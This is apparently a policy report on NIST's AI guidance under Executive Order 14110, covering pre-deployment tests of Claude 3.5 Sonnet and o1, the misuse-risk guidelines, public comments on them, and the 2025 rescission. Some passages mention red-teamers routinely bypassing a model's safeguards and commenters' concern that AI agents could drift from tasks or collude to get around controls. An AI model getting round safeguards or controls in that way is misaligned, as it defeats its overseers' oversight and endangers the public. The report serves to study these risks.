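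These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and they agree more on what happened than on why. Officials were willing to publish at least some red-teaming results, since NIST released the ARIA pilot report in November 2025, under Trump. That report identified its example applications only by letter, and its scenarios involved low-sensitivity risks, such as revealing the plot of a television series.

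### Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Safety Institute tested the most capable models separately. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements giving it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). With its British counterpart, the institute would research testing methods and suggest safety improvements. The order had not required companies to hand over models, and the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

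The first published result, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, appeared on 19 November 2024. The institutes had given Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They tested the model's biological knowledge, hacking skills, ability to develop software and AI, and safeguards.

The model solved 13 of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, one fewer than the best earlier model. On most biology questions it did clearly worse than human experts, but with access to specialised software it sometimes did better. In a test of improving other AI models, it achieved 57% of the best human improvement, compared with 48% for the best earlier model. Both institutes also red-teamed the model's safeguards and could routinely bypass the version they tested.

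In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, this time without an evaluation of safeguards. Given ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% at least once, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The institutes calculated the uncertainty from the spread of results across the challenges. For o1's score, this gives:

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

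The estimate could therefore easily be off by eight percentage points, and the models differed by ten points, or four of the 40 challenges. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the eight-point error suggests because both models attempted the same challenges, but 40 challenges are too few to measure a modest improvement precisely.

The tests may also have understated what o1 could do. The institutes had limited time to test an early version that had trouble using software tools, and they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They warned readers not to use the results to judge whether any model was "safe or appropriate for release", and the decision to release o1 remained with OpenAI.

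## The misuse-risk guidelines, July 2024 to January 2025

The AI Safety Institute's misuse-risk guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) describe how a developer could decide whether to release a model. They cover only deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or making sexual images of children. They leave out accidents and narrower models, such as those built only for biology.

The institute released a first draft of the guidelines on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts responded. The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

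### From threat to release decision

Both drafts describe the same process. Before training a model, the developer identifies who might misuse it and forecasts its capabilities. The developer then estimates the marginal risk, which is the harm the model would add beyond what those people could already do with existing tools. After training, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

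A model's marginal risk can be small even when its answers look alarming, as when a chatbot repeats a library book's account of a poison. The risk could be large if the chatbot guides a novice through steps that used to require a trained chemist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that even then, controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a developer does to its model.

The order of the steps also matters, because a company that has already paid for training and announced a launch date has a strong motive to find the risk acceptable. Deciding beforehand what would be too dangerous makes it harder for the company to relax that standard later.

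The guidelines divide this process into seven objectives. Each objective has two to five practices, with recommendations for carrying them out and a list of documents that would show whether the developer had done so.

### Before training: objectives 1 to 3

Suppose a developer has released Model A, which can explain known software flaws but rarely turns one into a working attack. The developer now plans a larger successor, Model B.

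Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse. The developer forecasts Model B's capabilities from "proxy models", similar models already in use, such as Model A. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names a type of attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm itself. One profile might describe a criminal gang that locks companies' files for ransom, and another a foreign government's hackers who want to shut down a power grid. The same capability can appear in both profiles because the two groups would use it differently.

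The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat. For common crimes, the January draft suggests starting from their current cost. Suppose ransom gangs cause losses of $400 million a year, and Model B would automate a task that takes 20% of their time. The gangs could do their old work in 80% of the time, so they could attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If losses rose in proportion, they would reach $500 million a year, and the marginal risk would be $100 million a year.

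The institute warns that real effects are less regular. The figure would be lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if cheaper attacks attract new criminals. Model B might also make each attack more likely to succeed, or let unskilled people carry one out.

For rare disasters, the developer can estimate marginal risk by multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If Model B raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on the grid from 1% to 1.5%, the marginal risk would be $50 million a year. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, so the institute suggests combining the estimates of several independent experts or studying past attacks.

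The developer's records for objective 1 would include the threat profiles, its reasons for choosing them and a risk assessment for each. The January draft adds a comparison of the predicted and actual impact of earlier models, which could reveal that a developer habitually underestimates risk.

Objective 2 is to plan how to manage the risk. In the July draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended setting a risk threshold for each threat profile, after weighing the model's benefits against its possible harms. Model B's developer might accept at most $50 million a year in added ransom losses. Since it expects $100 million, it would have to plan safeguards that cut those losses by at least half.

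The January draft replaces the thresholds with a list that matches each expected capability to safeguards. For example, the developer might decide that if Model B can break into a simulated company network unaided, only vetted security firms may use it. The developer would record how it chose the safeguards, why they should be enough, and what it will do if tests show they are not.

Objective 3 is to protect the model from theft. If the government hackers stole Model B's weights, they could run it on their own computers, and the developer could no longer block their accounts. The developer should assess who might try to steal the weights, including its own staff, and hire testers to attack its systems. The protections, such as limiting access to the weights, are much like those in the secure development profile. The developer should not develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy until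 it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. For this objective, it would summarise the evidence from its tests and the security measures it has taken.

### Testing and release: objectives 4 and 5

Objective 4 is to measure the risk. The developer starts with cheap, automated tests and moves to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Suppose Model B solves 22 of 40 hacking puzzles and Model A solved 12. The puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems, so the score does not show that Model B could attack a company. The developer therefore tests Model B in an isolated copy of a company network. A very low puzzle score would have been more informative, because a model that fails at puzzles is unlikely to manage harder real tasks.

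The guidelines advise testers to get the best performance they can from the model by improving its instructions, giving it suitable software tools or training it further. The institute calls this elicitation. Without elicitation, a test can make a model look safer than it would be if a determined attacker used it.

The developer then asks a red team to get past the model's safeguards. The team needs a clear goal, an incentive to succeed, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. It should also try different levels of access, from an ordinary user account to the weights themselves. If the team has two weeks and attackers could spend a year, the developer should give the team extra help or allow for the difference when interpreting the results. The developer should document the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and record the red team's expertise, time, access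 and success.

Objective 5 is to reduce the risk before release. To use the July draft's terms, suppose the developer expects its safeguards to prevent 70% of the added ransom losses. That would leave $30 million a year, with a $20 million margin of safety below the $50 million limit. But the red team gets past the safeguards in three days. The developer lowers its estimate to 40%, which leaves $60 million a year in losses, so the developer can no longer justify a general release.

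The developer could improve the safeguards, delay the release, or let vetted security firms use Model B first to find and fix flaws before criminals can exploit them. The institute cautions that a head start for defenders has limits, because many organisations are slow to install fixes and some old systems cannot receive them. Before any release, the developer would record its safeguards, the level of access it is offering, the remaining risk, and why it accepts that risk.

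The calculation is no more reliable than the 40% figure, which is largely the developer's guess. The institute acknowledges that few methods exist for judging whether safeguards will work in real conditions.

### After release: objectives 6 and 7

Objective 6 is to monitor the model and respond to misuse. Software can scan Model B's use for suspicious patterns and pass the worst cases to human reviewers. Misuse is difficult to identify in cybersecurity because a criminal trying to break into a system and a tester hired by its owner may ask for the same help. The developer should also plan its response to incidents, protect employees who report problems, pay researchers who find flaws, and promise not to sue or ban those who act in good faith. Its written policies on each of these would serve as documentation.

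Objective 7 covers disclosure. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, leaving out details that would help attackers. It also shares its methods with other companies and sends verified reports of misuse to incident databases. The developer could keep most of the documents from the earlier objectives private, so whether outsiders can check its work depends largely on this objective.

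### What changed in the second draft

The January draft has 58 pages before its notes, compared with 19 in the July draft. Most of the increase comes from three new appendices, on ways of measuring risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse.

The chemical and biological appendix sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have, and suggests stricter access for the more dangerous ones:

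| Type of capability | Example | Possible access rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing scientific literature | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Proof of a link to an institution, with closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | Help with spreading a dangerous agent | Very few users, strong security and continuous monitoring |

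This is more useful than a general instruction to match safeguards to risk, because it gives developers a starting point. A graduate student and a pharmaceutical company could both use the model to summarise papers, but the student would need a university's backing to get detailed laboratory help. The appendix also advises developers to consult specialists and the government, which may know about threats that companies do not.

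The institute warns in a footnote to each of the two appendices on misuse that some cross-references may not match the main text. This suggests that it assembled the draft in a hurry before the change of president.

NIST's announcement lists five improvements: more detail on evaluations, the two appendices on misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, better coverage of open models, and advice for other companies in the supply chain. It does not mention that the institute also weakened several recommendations:

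| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match capabilities to safeguards, considering the organisation's tolerance for risk |
| Release, if the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Development, if safeguards are not enough | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, with a delay if necessary |
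| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with other factors |
| Sharing of information | Include independent recipients who can publicly disclose failings | Share with other developers and companies "as appropriate" |

The loss of the thresholds matters most. The January draft still refers to an organisation's "risk tolerances", so a developer could set a numerical limit, but it could also follow the draft with only a list of safeguards and an argument that they are adequate. In that case, if the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, outsiders would have no earlier figure to hold the developer to.

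### Thresholds, testing and AI agents in the comments

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wrote one of the most detailed responses to the July draft. In their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They distinguished risk thresholds, which concern the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and whether it has adequate safeguards. The $50 million limit for Model B is a risk threshold and depends on guesses about gangs, victims and safeguards, but the developer can observe whether Model B can break into the test network.

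GovAI's researchers wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and to base release decisions on the capability thresholds. The January draft moves partly in this direction by linking safeguards to capabilities. The researchers had also proposed fixing the thresholds in advance, which the institute did not require.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted to know which models the guidelines covered. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrow models. They thought that few if any of these posed serious risks. They proposed stricter practices for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. Developers of those models would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a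 particular use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases.

The institute did not adopt the compute threshold, and its seven objectives do not mention safety cases. It did say that practices might vary with a developer's size and resources. It also added physical security to the planning stage, as GovAI's researchers had suggested.

SIIA objected that the July draft treated all dual-use models alike, and it wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. The institute concedes in a footnote to the January draft that developers may be unable to achieve some objectives fully with current science, and that the practices may only help them make progress. The footnote addresses much of SIIA's concern but does not identify those objectives.

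Others focused on testing. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked for more guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards. The AI Safety Institute expanded its advice on elicitation, especially for cyber tests, where the choice of software tools can greatly affect a model's score. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked developers to assess a model both alone and with the tools it might use. The January draft's appendix on measurement covers tests with and without tools.

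IAPS also wanted the institute to reorganise the objectives around the life of a model, from before training until after an incident, and to separate collecting information about misuse from responding to it. The institute kept its seven objectives, with both tasks in objective 6, but added a diagram linking the objectives to stages of development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), on the January draft, found the diagram's overlapping stages too vague for deciding when to act. It recommended seven stages with clearer boundaries, from data collection to monitoring and maintenance.

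It also proposed a new practice under objective 6, in which developers would study the misuse they had caught, the misuse they had missed at first and the reasons safeguards had failed, and use the findings to improve their methods. The January draft already recommends regular checks of detection systems, but the new practice would also cover other safeguards and how developers respond to the misuse they detect. That would help Model B's developer, whose safeguards might catch most suspicious requests while its staff took a month to act on them.

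AI agents were a common concern. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), Omaar, again writing for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, asked the institute to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that an agent's written output might not reveal the harm it was doing. They suggested monitoring an agent's effects on its surroundings and giving agents a way to identify themselves to the services they use. The January draft discusses agents mainly in the cyber appendix, and objective 6 includes neither measure.

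The Institute for Security and Technology went further and asked the AI Safety Institute to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. An agent with legitimate access might drift from its assigned task or work with other agents to get around controls. This threat does not fit easily in guidelines that assume a human wrongdoer. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but called for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, which MIRI had also wanted the Generative AI Profile to cover.

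### The dispute over open-weight models

The sharpest disagreement was over models whose weights anyone can download. The July draft warned that developers could do little to withdraw or control a model after publishing its weights, though it did not oppose publishing them. Several of the draft's main practices, such as blocking users and monitoring their requests, work only while the developer runs the model itself.

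Scholars at Stanford supported the draft overall in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024). But according to HAI's summary, they wanted developers to remain free to publish weights unless there was evidence of marginal risk. Schuett and colleagues recognised that open models help researchers, allow outside scrutiny and spread control more widely, but recommended that developers consider alternatives and assess the risks more thoroughly before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. They also recommended that developers not publish the weights of a model more capable than any other.

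The two positions differ mainly over what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under the Stanford approach, Model B's developer could publish the weights unless someone showed that this would add to the danger. Under GovAI's, the developer would first have to look harder for danger, and if Model B were the most capable model in the world, it would keep the weights private whatever it found. GovAI's researchers have the stronger case for the most capable models, because a developer cannot take back published weights if it later finds that its tests missed a danger. The Stanford view is more convincing for a model no better than those already available for download, since withholding it would hinder researchers and stop few attackers.

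The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for the guidelines to be consistent with other federal guidance, including a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The January draft cites that report to support its focus on marginal risk. The institute advised developers to consider offering a model through their own service before publishing its weights. For models already published, it suggested that developers provide a way to report misuse and cooperate with the websites that host the models.

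These changes were closer to what supporters of open models wanted. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta helped launch and which promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. But the institute kept its warning about published weights and its advice to test what attackers could do with them. It did not endorse GovAI's proposal to keep the weights of the most capable models private.

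The emphasis on marginal risk can hide a cumulative increase in possible harm. Suppose three companies publish models in turn, and each model makes possible 10% more harm than the one before. Each company could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total by about 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival would miss this increase. The institute recommends updating assessments as conditions change, but does not set a fixed baseline for comparison.

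### Who should carry the duties

The July draft concentrated on the company that first develops a model, because it knows the most about the model and controls its release. The draft gave other companies two short paragraphs. Commenters agreed that this was too little but disagreed about what to add. The Stanford scholars wanted similar guidance for the rest of the supply chain. Schuett and colleagues preferred to keep the focus on the original developer, but wanted it to also consider limits on how other companies could alter its model, set up channels for exchanging reports with them, and choose cloud providers that check the identity of customers who train large models.

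In January the institute added a section on eight other groups:

- Cloud providers can protect weights and match their security to the risk.
- Websites that host models can set terms of use and look for misuse.
- Companies that adapt or deploy a model can start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own product.
- App stores and similar platforms can add safeguards and report misuse.
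- Outside evaluators can check developers' work and help set standards.
- Academics can develop better tests and safeguards.
- Government agencies can study secret threats and enforce the law.
- Users and the public can report incidents and flaws.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed this expansion. The January draft also recommends that developers handle concerns from the public, while the July version mentioned only concerns from employees and contractors. This partly meets Omaar's request for a way to report misuse after release.

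The new section describes what each group can do, but not who must act when others fail to. Suppose Model B's developer publishes the weights, a small company retrains the model so that it no longer refuses criminal requests, and a website hosts the altered version. The developer cannot recall the weights, and the small company does not want to restore the safeguards. The website could remove the file, but other copies may already be circulating. Each could point to the others' role. GovAI's approach would at least have made the developer consider this risk before publishing, when it could still prevent the harm. But it might also have discouraged companies from sharing models that most people would use harmlessly.

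## The rescission of January 2025 and its legal effect

The AI Safety Institute published the second draft of its misuse-risk guidelines on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, the order behind the draft, according to MeriTalk. Trump revoked it on 20 January through Executive Order 14148 and set a new AI policy on 23 January through Executive Order 14179. Neither of Trump's orders withdrew any NIST document.

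### The two orders

Trump's Executive Order 14148 cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's follow-up order of March 2025, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) in the text that the Federal Register (2025) printed on 28 January. In the statement of purpose, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason for cancelling an order on AI. He left some of Biden's AI policy in place. Biden's January 2025 orders on AI data centres and on cybersecurity were still in force when the law firm Wiley Rein wrote its alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

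Also on 20 January, Trump told agencies not to issue new rules until one of the new administration's appointees had approved them. The law firm Covington's *President Trump’s Executive Orders and Memoranda* (2025) notes that "rule" included guidance documents. NIST published the final version of its guidelines on differential privacy on 6 March, so any delay from the freeze was short.

Executive Order 14179 made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The White House's same-day fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), says the new order cancelled Biden's 2023 order. But the new order refers to the 2023 order as already revoked, so the correct revocation date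 is 20 January.

### The review of earlier actions

Section 5(a) of Executive Order 14179, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), assigned the review of what agencies had done under the 2023 order to three White House officials: the assistant for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Those posts went to Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Michael Waltz, according to Grant in *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. The officials were to work with the heads of whichever agencies they considered relevant.

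The review covered "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the 2023 order. Officials had to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of AI dominance. The words "may be" meant they could identify a document without finding that it had actually hindered anyone.

Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". This wording left more room for judgement than the previous step. Until an agency could finish, it had to offer every exemption the law allowed.

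The review procedure suits binding rules better than voluntary guidance such as the Generative AI Profile. If the officials had reviewed the profile, they could have objected to its actions on bias, since Trump's order called for AI free from "engineered social agendas", or kept it as a help to companies adopting AI. An objection would have required the Commerce Department to consider changing the profile, but exemptions would have made no difference because the profile was voluntary.

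The AI Risk Management Framework was outside this review because it predates the 2023 order. The White House dealt with it separately in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The order required the officials to start the review "immediately" but set no deadline for finishing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes a 180-day review, but the 180-day limit applied to the action plan.

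The White House does not appear to have published any result of the review, and the order did not require it to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced what followed from Executive Order 14179 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The report lists two new budget office memoranda and the action plan, but no findings from the review. This is fairly weak evidence that none were published, because the auditors were cataloguing agencies' current duties and not looking for the review. NIST's summary of the order, last updated in March 2026, mentions the review but gives no outcome. Readers therefore have to check the status of each document to learn whether it survived.

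### What the rescission changed

A new President can immediately cancel a predecessor's executive orders and direct agencies to withdraw their guidance. Repealing a regulation takes longer because the agency must follow set procedures. The Congressional Research Service explained this before Trump's first term, in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* (2016).

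Cancelling an order does not by itself withdraw the guidance that agencies wrote under it. When Barack Obama cancelled two of George W. Bush's orders on regulation in 2009, he used the same order to tell agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them, as Richards recounts. Trump's instruction was weaker because it depended on the outcome of a review.

For the work that Biden had assigned, the rescission had these effects:

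| Type of work | Example | Effect of the rescission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished task | Red-teaming guidelines | NIST no longer had to write them, but still could |
| Deadline not yet reached | Progress report on global standards, due 22 January 2025 | The deadline lapsed |
| Final guidance | Generative AI Profile | It stayed available unless NIST withdrew it |
| Public draft | Misuse-risk guidelines | NIST could finish, change or abandon it |
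| Binding memorandum to agencies | Budget office rules on using AI | It stayed in force until the budget office replaced it in April 2025 |

NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, so rescinding the order did not change its legal status. Companies could keep using the secure development profile after 20 January as they had before. The main change was that the President no longer required NIST to maintain or complete the work.

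Neither of Trump's orders creates a right that a party could enforce against the government in court, and the 2023 order didn't either. A company that considered the Generative AI Profile an obstacle to American AI dominance therefore could not sue under section 5 to have it removed.

Other agencies did remove guidance. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that Trump's orders led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department to take AI documents off their websites. One of the commission's documents dated from May 2023, five months before Biden's order. Its removal shows that an agency's leaders can withdraw guidance whether or not an executive order called for it. NIST's leaders could have done the same. The underlying federal laws still applied after the removals, according to Cooley's subtitle, so employers gained no new freedom to use AI to discriminate.

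### The authority that Congress gave NIST

Policy that rests only on executive orders can change with every new administration. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order that required federal contractors to post notices about union membership. Bill Clinton cancelled it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed the cancellation in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's decision in 2009. A statute is more durable because a President cannot repeal it by order.

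NIST's work on AI rests on two statutes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, gave NIST a permanent mission in AI standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told NIST to continue that work, added a power to create testbeds, and called for cybersecurity tools and best practices for AI. Most of the relevant provisions are in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. They cover much of what Biden had ordered, but only some of them are mandatory:

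| Work under the 2023 order | Closest provision in the statute | Must NIST do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI Profile | Develop a voluntary risk management framework and update it periodically | Yes, for the framework itself |
| Plan for global standards | Take part in developing AI standards | Yes |
| Misuse-risk guidelines | Advance guidelines and methods for AI | Yes, but NIST chooses the subjects |
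| Red-teaming guidance and benchmarks | Support best practices for safety, resistance to attack, auditing and benchmarks | No, but it may |
| Testing environments | Establish testbeds | No, but it may |

Section 278h-1 let NIST continue this work but did not require any of these particular documents, since it does not mention generative AI, red-teaming or dual-use foundation models. The first draft of the misuse-risk guidelines cited both the statute and the 2023 order, and after the rescission the statute alone gave NIST enough authority to continue. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so a Secretary who disliked the guidelines could leave them unfinished without breaking the law.

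The statute also limits how far a President can redirect NIST's work. NIST must support guidelines for testing whether training data and AI applications are biased, and its risk management framework must include common definitions of "fairness" and "bias", among other terms. The White House could tell NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, but NIST would still have to define "fairness" and "bias" unless Congress changed the law. Section 278h-1 does not mention misinformation or climate change, so it does not require the framework to address them.

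Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, the last year listed. Congress has to provide the funds separately, so NIST could have full legal authority for a project and still be unable to pay for it.

The AI Safety Institute was in a weaker position because section 278h-1 does not require NIST to have such an institute. The rescission did not abolish it, since the 2023 order had not created it, and Executive Order 14179 did not mention it. The institute had about 30 employees at the time and an uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

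### Changes to NIST's website

Before the rescission, NIST had a page about the 2023 order that listed its tasks and linked to its publications and announcements. NIST later cut the page to one sentence giving the dates of the order and its rescission. The earlier version survives in a collection by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), which copied more than 250 government documents and web pages on AI and related subjects. The collection is dated 13 January, a week before Trump took office.

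NIST created a different page, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, on 21 January, the day after the rescission. It lists the two statutes first, then presidential orders and plans. It still includes the 2023 order, labelled "Rescinded 1/20/2025", with a short description of the work. Putting the statutes first may simply be good organisation, but it also makes clear that NIST's AI programme did not depend on Biden.

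The rescission did not force NIST to stop consulting on its draft misuse-risk guidelines. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after the rescission, NIST updated its page on the guidelines and continued to invite comments. Its October 2023 announcement of its assignments under the order was still online in August 2026.

### The arguments over the rescission

The White House argued that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It said the burden on companies would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in AI. The Republican platform had called the order "dangerous", and Senator Ted Cruz had called the Biden administration's AI safety standards "woke", according to FedScoop. Grant supported the rescission as a way of "cleaning house" before competing with China.

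The 2023 order required a few companies to report on their most powerful models, but NIST's documents imposed no duties of their own, so the complaint about burdens applies much better to the reporting requirement than to the guidance. Critics could reasonably worry that the voluntary guidance would later become compulsory, since the order had opened routes to that through federal purchasing and critical infrastructure. That worry was a stronger reason to close those routes than to abandon the guidance.

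Opponents of the rescission pointed out that the order had much in common with Trump's earlier policy. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that agencies' work under Biden was "largely in line" with Trump's first-term priorities. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The record supports them on NIST's role. In his 2019 order on AI, Trump had directed NIST to plan for federal involvement in technical standards, and the framework reflected principles from his 2020 order. Both orders were still in force in 2025.

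Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House official, was more worried about how companies and agencies would behave. He expected some companies to pause their safety measures and perhaps resist working with safety institutes abroad. Many in the industry had said that companies could adopt good practices voluntarily, and he called the rescission a "live experiment" to test that claim. He also worried that the administration would remove the budget office's rules for agencies, in which case "we will have no protections at all" (Route Fifty, *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order*, 2025). The budget office replaced the rules in April.

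Shaundra Watson of BSA, the software industry group, told IAPP that completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace it, which was a sound reading of the law. The Council on Foreign Relations went further, arguing that the rescission had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. The Biden administration had also reported that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025. This overstated NIST's progress, since some of its guidelines were still drafts and it had not yet released others.

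## What happened to each document after the rescission

NIST does not appear to have formally withdrawn any document it produced under the 2023 order. After the rescission, it finished its guidelines on differential privacy and reissued its plan for global standards, but left the misuse-risk guidelines as a draft. Several other documents never appeared. In summer 2025, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave NIST new tasks, including revising the AI Risk Management Framework.

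### The status of each deliverable in December 2026

| Deliverable | On 20 January 2025 | Later changes | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final | None known | Final and still published |
| Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Final | None known, but NIST is updating the framework it extends | Final and still published |
| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | Final | None known | Final and still published |
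| Global standards plan (AI 100-5) | Final | New edition in April 2025 (AI 100-5e2025) | Revised |
| Differential privacy guidelines (SP 800-226) | Public draft | Final version on 6 March 2025 | Finished after the rescission |
| Misuse-risk guidelines (AI 800-1) | Second public draft | Comments closed on 15 March 2025 | Still a draft |
| Red-teaming guidelines | Not issued | Manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026 | Never issued as such |
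| Guidance on synthetic content | Not issued | None known | Never issued as a separate document |
| Guidelines and tools for agencies' minimum risk practices | No separate document known | Budget office replaced the underlying rules in April 2025 | Apparently never issued |
| Progress report on the standards plan | Due two days later | Deadline lapsed | Never published |
| Evaluation initiative (GenAI and ARIA) | Under way | ARIA pilot report in November 2025 | Continuing |
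| Testing environments | Dioptra released, agreement signed with the Energy Department | No published results known | Dioptra still available |
| Work on screening orders for DNA and RNA | Begun | Trump ordered a new White House framework in May 2025 | No finished guidance known |

NIST kept pointing readers to the finished documents. In June 2026, it still listed the Generative AI Profile beside the AI Risk Management Framework, and a March 2026 list of publications marked the secure development profile as final (NIST). In slides for a January workshop on AI and cybersecurity, NIST (2026) linked to the secure development profile and to Dioptra.

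The Generative AI Profile is still online, but NIST does not seem to have added any risks to it, although it had promised to do so as evidence appeared. The profile therefore still contains the judgement, based on studies from 2024 or earlier, that language models give little help to someone planning a biological attack.

NIST left some references to the 2023 order on its website. In April 2026 it still explained there that it had written the secure development profile to support Executive Order 14110. The abstract of the global standards plan, however, changed between editions. In the July 2024 edition, Dunietz and colleagues wrote that the plan fulfilled the order's mandate, and promised an implementation plan for the following 180 days. The April 2025 abstract mentions neither the order nor the implementation plan, and describes the document as the work of the Commerce Department with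 other agencies (Dunietz and colleagues). Both editions remained online.

### The differential privacy guidelines

NIST's guidelines on differential privacy and on misuse risk both came from Biden's 2023 order, and both were still public drafts when Trump took office. NIST had introduced the differential privacy draft in December 2023 as a response to the order, but it still published the final version 45 days after the rescission (Near and Darais, document history).

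Timing probably explains part of the difference. At the rescission, the differential privacy draft was 13 months old and the second misuse-risk draft was five days old. The comment period for the misuse-risk draft was still open when NIST finished the differential privacy document.

The subject of the differential privacy guidelines may also have helped NIST finish them. NIST called differential privacy "a relatively mature technology" and pointed out that large technology companies and the Census Bureau already used it. Guidelines that help a buyer check a vendor's claims are also hard to describe as an obstacle to American AI dominance. The misuse-risk guidelines are easier to criticize on those grounds because they advise companies to delay releasing a model if the danger is too great. This explanation is a guess, since NIST does not appear to have given a reason for finishing one set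 of guidelines and not the other.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST and continued to work with NIST's other AI programmes.

The institute's original mission was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust by evaluating models and developing standards. According to slides by NIST (2025) from the week after the announcement, CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and for joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The new mission still included security, but its emphasis moved from protecting the public to working with companies.

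How much changed in practice is debatable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and cited CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluations, and the risks of domestic and foreign models (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

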